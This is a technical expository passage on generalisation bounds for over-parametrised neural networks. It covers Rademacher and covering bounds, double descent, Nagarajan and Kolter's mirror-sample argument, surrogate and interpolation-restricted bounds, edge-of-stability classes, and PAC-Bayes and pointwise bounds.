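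Graf and colleagues compared several Rademacher complexity bounds on convolutional networks with 6 and 11 layers trained on CIFAR-10. They describe the resulting guarantees as typically vacuous but use their own bound as a measure of capacity. When they limited the norms in that bound while training ResNet18, the network reached similar accuracy with much smaller capacity.

A bound for a single trained network can be much tighter than one that covers a whole class. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) bounds the error of a given trained network by dividing the input space into small areas and using the fraction of the samples that falls in each. Its bound becomes non-vacuous at roughly ten thousand samples.

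## Networks with more weights than data

Many networks used in practice have more weights than training examples. Covers based on rounding or on sign patterns need more than one nat per weight at any useful radius, so when W exceeds n, the complexity term in the oracle inequality exceeds its constant. The smallest constant above, 16.7, is four times the largest L2 error possible in the running example.

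If the network interpolates noisy responses, meaning that it fits them exactly, a better cover does not make the oracle inequality useful. The proof splits the L2 error into T_1 + T_2, where T_2 is twice the sample average of the estimate's excess loss over m. If the noise has variance σ², the training loss of m averages σ² and that of an interpolating estimate is zero, so T_2 averages −2σ². T_1 must then average the L2 error plus 2σ². The cover is used to bound T_1, so the resulting bound is at least 2σ², however accurate the estimate is.

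### Fitting random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that ordinary networks can fit random labels exactly. A network with about 1.6 million weights matched every training label after the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 were replaced with random ones. It classified 10% of new images correctly, the rate of guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation, the same network again matched every training label, but it classified about 86% of new images correctly.

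A class that can match random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum, so a bound on the whole class cannot distinguish the two runs. The runs differ in their data and in which interpolating function training finds. Theorists therefore looked for smaller classes that contain the functions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few training examples. Most of the resulting bounds depend on the norms of the trained weights or on their distance from the random starting weights.

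### The second fall in test error

As a model grows, its test error often falls at first, rises sharply around the size at which it can first interpolate the training data, and then falls again. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) describes this pattern, known as double descent.

Linear regression shows the same pattern. Suppose the d inputs are independent standard normal variables and the responses are pure noise with variance 1, so that m = 0. With d < n − 1, the expected L2 error of least squares is d/(n − d − 1). With d > n + 1, infinitely many weight vectors interpolate the data, and gradient descent started at zero finds the shortest one. Its expected L2 error is n/(d − n − 1). For n = 100 the values are:

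| Inputs d | Training loss | Expected L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above zero | 0.11 |
| 50 | above zero | 1.0 |
| 90 | above zero | 10 |
| 110 | zero | 11 |
| 200 | zero | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | zero | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | zero | 0.01 |

Near d = n, fitting the noise takes very large weights. When d is much larger than n, the shortest solution spreads the noise over many small weights that hardly affect predictions at new inputs, but it also spreads the signal. If m(x) = w·x, the shortest interpolating vector recovers on average only a fraction n/d of the squared length of w, so in this model the error does not reach zero in its second fall.

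Zhou and colleagues study a model in which a few strong inputs with variance 1 determine m, and many weak inputs, unrelated to the response, share a total variance of λ. As the number of weak inputs grows, the predictions of the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly approach those of ridge regression on the strong inputs alone. This ridge regression is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. The weights on the weak inputs fit the noise. With one strong input of coefficient 1, noise variance 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 100, the L2 error is about 0.0002 although the training loss is zero. Least squares on the strong input alone has an error of about 0.0001.

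### Complexity measures and real error

A bound that is too large could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and other settings, and compared over 40 complexity measures with the networks' generalisation error. Many norm-based measures ranked the networks badly, and some tended to be larger for networks that generalised better. Measures of flatness, meaning how far the weights can move before the training loss rises, did best. In a follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found no measure that ranked networks correctly under every kind of change they tried.

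Norm-based bounds can also grow with the sample size while the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with one image per step. They stopped when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. As the number n of training images grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. The spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar bound by Neyshabur and colleagues therefore grew at least like n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the test error by a factor of 2.7 but raises the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

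The bounds behaved better when each SGD step used more images. Bounds that count weights do fall with n, since the number of weights is fixed. The other bounds may rise because trained networks have unusual margins only around the training points. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), looked for this effect and found no strong evidence that it was the cause.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's argument

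If the norms grow with n, perhaps they describe the wrong class, and a more careful choice would give a small bound. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that in some problems even the best choice fails. Their argument concerns bounds on the absolute difference between expected and sample error, where the error is the proportion of wrong classifications. It has five steps:

1. A uniform bound with confidence 1 − δ has to hold on some set of samples that has probability at least 1 − δ. On each of those samples, it has to hold for every function in the class.
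2. The smallest class that can serve contains only the functions that training returns on samples in that set.
3. Training works well, so the function trained on a typical sample has a test error of at most a small ε.
4. Every sample S has a mirror image S' with the same distribution as S. The function trained on S is wrong at every point of S'.
5. The chance that S or S' falls outside the chosen set is at most 2δ. For δ up to 1/4, the set therefore contains some typical S together with its mirror image S'. The bound has to cover the function trained on S when evaluated on S', where its expected error is at most ε and its sample error is 1.

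The uniform bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, although the actual generalisation error is at most ε. Excluding bad samples does not help, because the excluded set has to be the same for all functions, and every function has its own bad sample.

The linear example shows how a mirror image can arise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two parts, x_1 = 2yu and x_2 = z. The vector u has squared length 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The vector z has D independent normal entries with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier predicts the sign of w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2. One pass of gradient descent from zero gives w_1 = 2nu and w_2 equal to the sum of the vectors y_i·z_i.

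At a new input, the first part contributes 2nu·2yu = 4y. The second part contributes normally distributed noise with standard deviation 32·√(n/D), which is 1 if D = 1,024n. The classifier is then wrong only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations in the direction of the wrong label, which happens about 0.003% of the time. At a training input, w_2 contains that input's noise vector, which adds about 32 to the output in the direction of the correct label, for a total of about 36.

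Suppose we reverse the sign of z in every training example and leave everything else unchanged. The new sample has the same distribution as the old one because the normal distribution is symmetric. But the output in the direction of the correct label is now about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

A norm-based bound is no better. The weight vector has length 6√n and the inputs have length about √32, so linear functions with weights of that length have Rademacher complexity at most about 34. Dividing by the margin of 36 and multiplying by the symmetrisation factor of 2 gives a bound of about 1.9. More data does not improve this bound because the sample size cancels.

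Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each label identified the input's sphere. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, or about 100 million weights, on 4,000 to 65,000 points. Its test error fell like n^(−1/2). They constructed the mirror image by moving every training point radially to the other sphere and reversing its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were 60,000. They conjecture that deep networks trained with SGD have decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale, with small irregularities near the training points.

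### One-sided bounds and simpler surrogates

Zhou and colleagues argue that the failure in step 5 is harmless. The function trained on S has low expected error and high error on S', whereas a useful guarantee only has to rule out high expected error with low sample error. In the linear example, a one-sided bound over the same class would be at most ε, because every typical function in it has an expected error of at most ε. This explanation is circular, because defining the class requires knowing that its functions predict well.

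Existing proofs do not use the difference between the two directions. Reversing all the random signs leaves their distribution unchanged, so a Rademacher complexity bounds both directions equally. Covering arguments have the same limitation because they bound the Rademacher complexity.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply by applying the uniform bound to a different function. Let Q be a simpler surrogate for the trained function h. The generalisation error of h is the sum of three differences:

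- the expected loss of h minus that of Q;
- the expected loss of Q minus its training loss;
- the training loss of Q minus that of h.

A uniform bound over a class of surrogates controls only the middle difference, so the others need separate arguments. In the linear example, a natural surrogate sets w_2 to zero. It makes no errors and has few weights, and the normal calculation above shows that h has almost the same expected error. Nagarajan and Kolter noted this surrogate but consider it an incomplete explanation, because its bound does not account for the effect of w_2.

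For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues use the shortest vector that interpolates the responses with the noise removed. This surrogate is not close to h on the training data, where its loss is the average squared noise. They also study a classification problem in which the inputs are strings of bits and the label is whether most of the bits are ones (ties aside). Their learning method classifies every string correctly except those made by flipping all the bits of a training string. If it were trained on these flipped strings instead, it would misclassify exactly the original training strings, so the two-sided uniform deviation is close to 1.

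The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training string and redraws them at random for each prediction. With 100-bit strings, n = 1,000 and k = 30, its probability of error at any given input is at most about one in a million. There are 2^70,000 possible surrogates, so the entropy is about 48,500 nats, almost 50 times n. The resulting bound on the generalisation error of the original method is still only 0.000013, because Massart's lemma multiplies the square root of the entropy by the size of the functions, and the surrogates' losses are tiny.

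### Bounds over functions that fit the data

Another reply keeps the trained function and takes the supremum only over functions with zero training loss. Zhou and colleagues show that this restriction is necessary in their regression model. The shortest interpolating vector has a squared length of about σ²n/λ, and a ball that contains it also contains functions whose gap between training and expected loss grows like √(n/λ). Even the class of typical interpolating fits has a two-sided deviation of at least 3σ². When there are no strong inputs, reversing the signs of the weak inputs in the training sample gives a new sample on which the fit predicts −Y instead of Y. Its loss on that sample is 4σ², while its expected loss is σ².

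The training loss is zero, so the bound on the deviation must approach exactly σ² to show that the estimate converges to m. In the oracle inequality, a factor of 2 multiplies only the approximation error, but here it would leave an error of σ² even with unlimited data. The 2010 bounds for smooth losses have almost the right form but contain a large constant and logarithms.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound with the correct constant for linear regression with normal inputs. With high probability, every interpolating weight vector of length at most B has an expected loss of at most about B²·V/n, where V is the total variance of the inputs, from which a small number of strong inputs can be left out. In the model with strong and weak inputs, n = 10,000, λ = 100 and σ = 1, the shortest interpolating vector has a length of about 11, with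 1 from the signal and σ·√(n/λ) = 10 from the noise. The bound is then 11²·100/10,000 = 1.21, compared with a noise level of 1. The two are close because interpolation uses most of the allowed length, so little is left for changes to the weights that make predictions worse.

The factor omitted here tends to 1 as n grows, but it contains a constant that may be as large as 66, and with that value n = 10,000 is still too small for the theorem to apply. The theorem also requires normal inputs. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) calculates the corresponding quantities for a non-linear model, a network with a fixed random hidden layer. In one setting, the ordinary uniform bound over a norm ball diverges, but the bound over interpolating functions in the same ball stays finite and informative.

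### Covers for networks trained by gradient descent

Interpolation can be harmful. Kohler and Krzyżak (2019) prove in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well* that an estimate whose training loss is very close to the smallest that any function can achieve has an L2 error of at least 1/6 for some distribution, however large n is. In that distribution, the regression function m is zero, Y is +1 or −1, and X takes finitely many values.

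An interpolating estimate can have a large error when X is discrete. For example, if X is equally likely to be any of n fixed points and n is large, about 37% of the points occur exactly once in the sample. At each of them, the estimate has to predict +1 or −1 when the right answer is 0, so its L2 error is at least about 0.37. This argument fails if X has a density bounded above and away from zero, because an estimate can then fit the noise in narrow spikes around the sample points and be accurate everywhere else. Some other interpolating methods reach the minimax rate in that case.

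Kohler and Krzyżak study a network that is a weighted sum of many small logistic networks. They show that gradient descent brings its training loss close enough to the minimum for the lower bound to apply. The inner weights start at random values in [−n^4, n^4]. Even with one input and subnetworks of two layers with two units each, the theorem uses n^37 subnetworks and 2n^97 gradient descent steps.

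Almost the same architecture gives a good estimate under different training settings. In *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2022), Kohler and Krzyżak start the first-layer weights in a range of order n^(1/(1+d)), up to logarithms, and the other inner weights in a range of order (log n)². The output weights start at zero, and the training loss includes a penalty on their squares. Gradient descent takes t steps of size η, with ηt of order log n, compared with 2n² in the negative result.

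The short training time keeps the weights close to their starting values. A step that moves the weight vector by a distance s lowers the penalised loss by at least s²/(2η). The loss starts at some value F_0 and cannot fall below zero, so the squared step lengths add up to at most 2ηF_0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the whole path has length at most

√(2ηt·F_0).

Since the network starts as the zero function, F_0 is the average of the Y_i², which is at most of order log n with high probability. The path length is therefore of order log n.

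The trained network thus belongs, with high probability, to a class with bounded weights that does not depend on the data. The smoothness-based covers described above give this class an entropy of order n^(d/(1+d)), up to an arbitrarily small power of n. Dividing by n gives an estimation error of order

n^(−1/(1+d)).

The same cover for weights up to n^4 would have an entropy of at least n^(4d), which is useless.

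The rate n^(−1/(1+d)) is optimal, up to the small power of n, when m has smoothness ½. The theorem also covers smoothness up to 1, where the minimax rate is faster. In *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, Kohler obtains nearly n^(−2p/(2p+d)) for every smoothness p ≥ ½, using a better approximation result for networks with bounded weights. The extra weights help because, with enough random subnetworks, some are likely to start with inner weights close to those of a good approximation, and gradient descent then only has to give them suitable output weights. The same rate holds if the inner weights never change.

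This approach needs enormous networks. For d = 10 and subnetworks of 20 units per layer, the 2022 theorem uses n^82 subnetworks. The proofs also do not cover the properties that make deep networks attractive in high dimensions. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer show in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) that gradient descent can adapt to inputs on a low-dimensional surface, and that the observations may depend on each other if the dependence decays exponentially fast. They report that, for compositions of simple functions, nobody knows whether gradient descent can achieve the fast rates of least squares without the network size or the number of steps growing exponentially with n.

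### Sparsity and computation

Schmidt-Hieber's theory allows more weights than observations if most of the weights are zero. In another published discussion of his paper, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) looked for such sparsity in VGG-19, an image classifier with about 143 million weights, trained on about 1.2 million images. The weights of its first fully connected layer are close to normally distributed, with 98% of them between −0.0052 and 0.0057, and show no sparse structure.

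Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether SGD reaches the accuracy that the theory gives for least squares. They generated noiseless responses m(x) = φ(θ·x), where θ is a random direction in 500 dimensions. The function φ was either a rescaled tanh or a combination of powers of tanh chosen to be uncorrelated, under a normal distribution, with every polynomial of degree up to four. Schmidt-Hieber's theory suggests an error of order (log n)²/n for both, which is about 0.0006 at n = 250,000, ignoring constants.

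In the experiments, ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 75,000 to 250,000 observations, learned the tanh function even from the smaller samples but had difficulty with the other function at every depth. Over-parametrisation did not cause this difficulty, because the networks have at most about 70,000 weights, fewer than the number of observations. The oracle inequality allows for such failures only through Δ, the unknown gap in training loss.

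### Functions that gradient descent can stably reach

Another approach is to study where gradient descent can settle rather than the path it takes. Near a minimum with curvature κ, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηκ|, so the distance shrinks only if κ is below 2/η. As a neural network trains, the largest curvature of its training loss typically rises until it hovers around 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability. Solutions with a curvature of at most 2/η form a class that depends on the data and the step size but not on the number of weights.

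Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, study this class for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They prove that the curvature condition bounds a weighted path norm, in which a unit contributes little if it is active on few training inputs. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the training loss is zero, this norm is at most 1/η − ½.

When the inputs lie on a sphere, this limit on the weighted norm hardly restricts fully connected networks. A half-space can separate any one training input from the others, so a unit can be active at just that input. A unit that raises the output there by 1 adds only √2/n² to the weighted norm. Interpolating n arbitrary responses of size 1 can therefore be done with a weighted norm of √2/n, while the limit is 9.5 at η = 0.1. Earlier work had shown that guarantees for fully connected networks become vacuous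 as the inputs concentrate near a sphere.

In a convolutional network, each unit acts only on small patches of the input, each containing m of the d coordinates. Patches of a point on a high-dimensional sphere do not lie on a sphere, and a half-space that contains one patch usually contains many others. For inputs uniform on the sphere, Liang and colleagues bound the difference between expected and training loss by a term of order n^(−1/6 + O(m/d)), up to logarithms. The bound holds for all stable solutions of any width and does not require a smooth regression function or sparse weights.

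The result depends on the data. On constructed datasets whose patches can be isolated by half-spaces, a convolutional network can interpolate arbitrary responses and still satisfy the stability condition. The patches in CIFAR-10 are highly concentrated, which makes them hard to isolate this way. The theory so far covers only networks with one hidden layer, because in a deeper network the inputs to the later layers change during training.

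### PAC-Bayes bounds

A cover gives every function in the class the same complexity. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow it to differ between functions. One chooses a probability distribution π over the functions before seeing the data, known as the prior, and a distribution Q afterwards, known as the posterior. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, all posteriors Q satisfy

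average expected loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √((KL(Q, π) + log(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

KL(Q, π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of the log ratio of Q's density to π's. If π is uniform over N functions and Q selects one of them, the divergence is log N and the inequality is essentially a union bound. For a network, Q is often a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The more noise can be added to the weights before the training loss rises, the wider Q can be and the smaller the divergence. This helps explain why flatness predicted generalisation in the large comparison by Jiang and colleagues.

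Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this approach to obtain a non-vacuous bound of 16% on the error of a network with about 471,000 weights, trained on 55,000 MNIST images with the digits grouped into two classes. The test error was about 3%. The divergence was about 5,000 nats, or 0.01 nats per weight, compared with 20 or more per weight for rounding. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) obtained a bound of about 17% on CIFAR-10 for compressed networks, using part of the training data to choose the prior.

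PAC-Bayes and compression bounds apply to a randomised or compressed network rather than the one that training produced. Nagarajan and Kolter show that in their examples PAC-Bayes bounds for the trained network itself are also nearly vacuous, because they are at least as large as the two-sided uniform bound.

### Bounds for the trained network itself

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the PAC-Bayes idea to a single trained network without added noise. They define the pointwise dimension of a function f at radius ε as log(1/π(B)), where B is the set of functions within ε of f and π is a prior. If π is uniform over the N members of an ε-cover, B contains at least one member, so the pointwise dimension is at most log N. It is much smaller when many members lie within ε of f.

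For a fully connected network, they bound the difference between expected and training loss by an order of

√( (1/n)·Σ (r_l + r_(l−1))·k_(l−1) ),

where the sum runs over all layers including the output, r_l is the number of units in layer l, and k_l is the effective rank of that layer's outputs on the data. The effective rank counts the directions in which the outputs vary appreciably.

A network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 units has about two million weights. If its hidden layers have an effective rank of 5, the sum is about 35,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula then gives 0.19 at n = 1,000,000, compared with 2.2 if the layers have the full rank of 1,000. In Li and Xu's experiments, effective ranks fell during training, and Li and Xu's complexity measure fell as networks grew. Most layers of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective rank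 near zero.

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument also covers bounds that take a different value for each function, but it does not rule out Li and Xu's bound. Li and Xu bound only how much the expected loss exceeds the training loss, and their bound depends on the sample as well as the weights. However, their unconditional theorem measures the effective ranks partly under the unknown input distribution. Computing the bound from the training sample alone requires the main directions in each layer's outputs to be similar on the sample and on new data. Proving this from natural assumptions about the network's features is an open problem.
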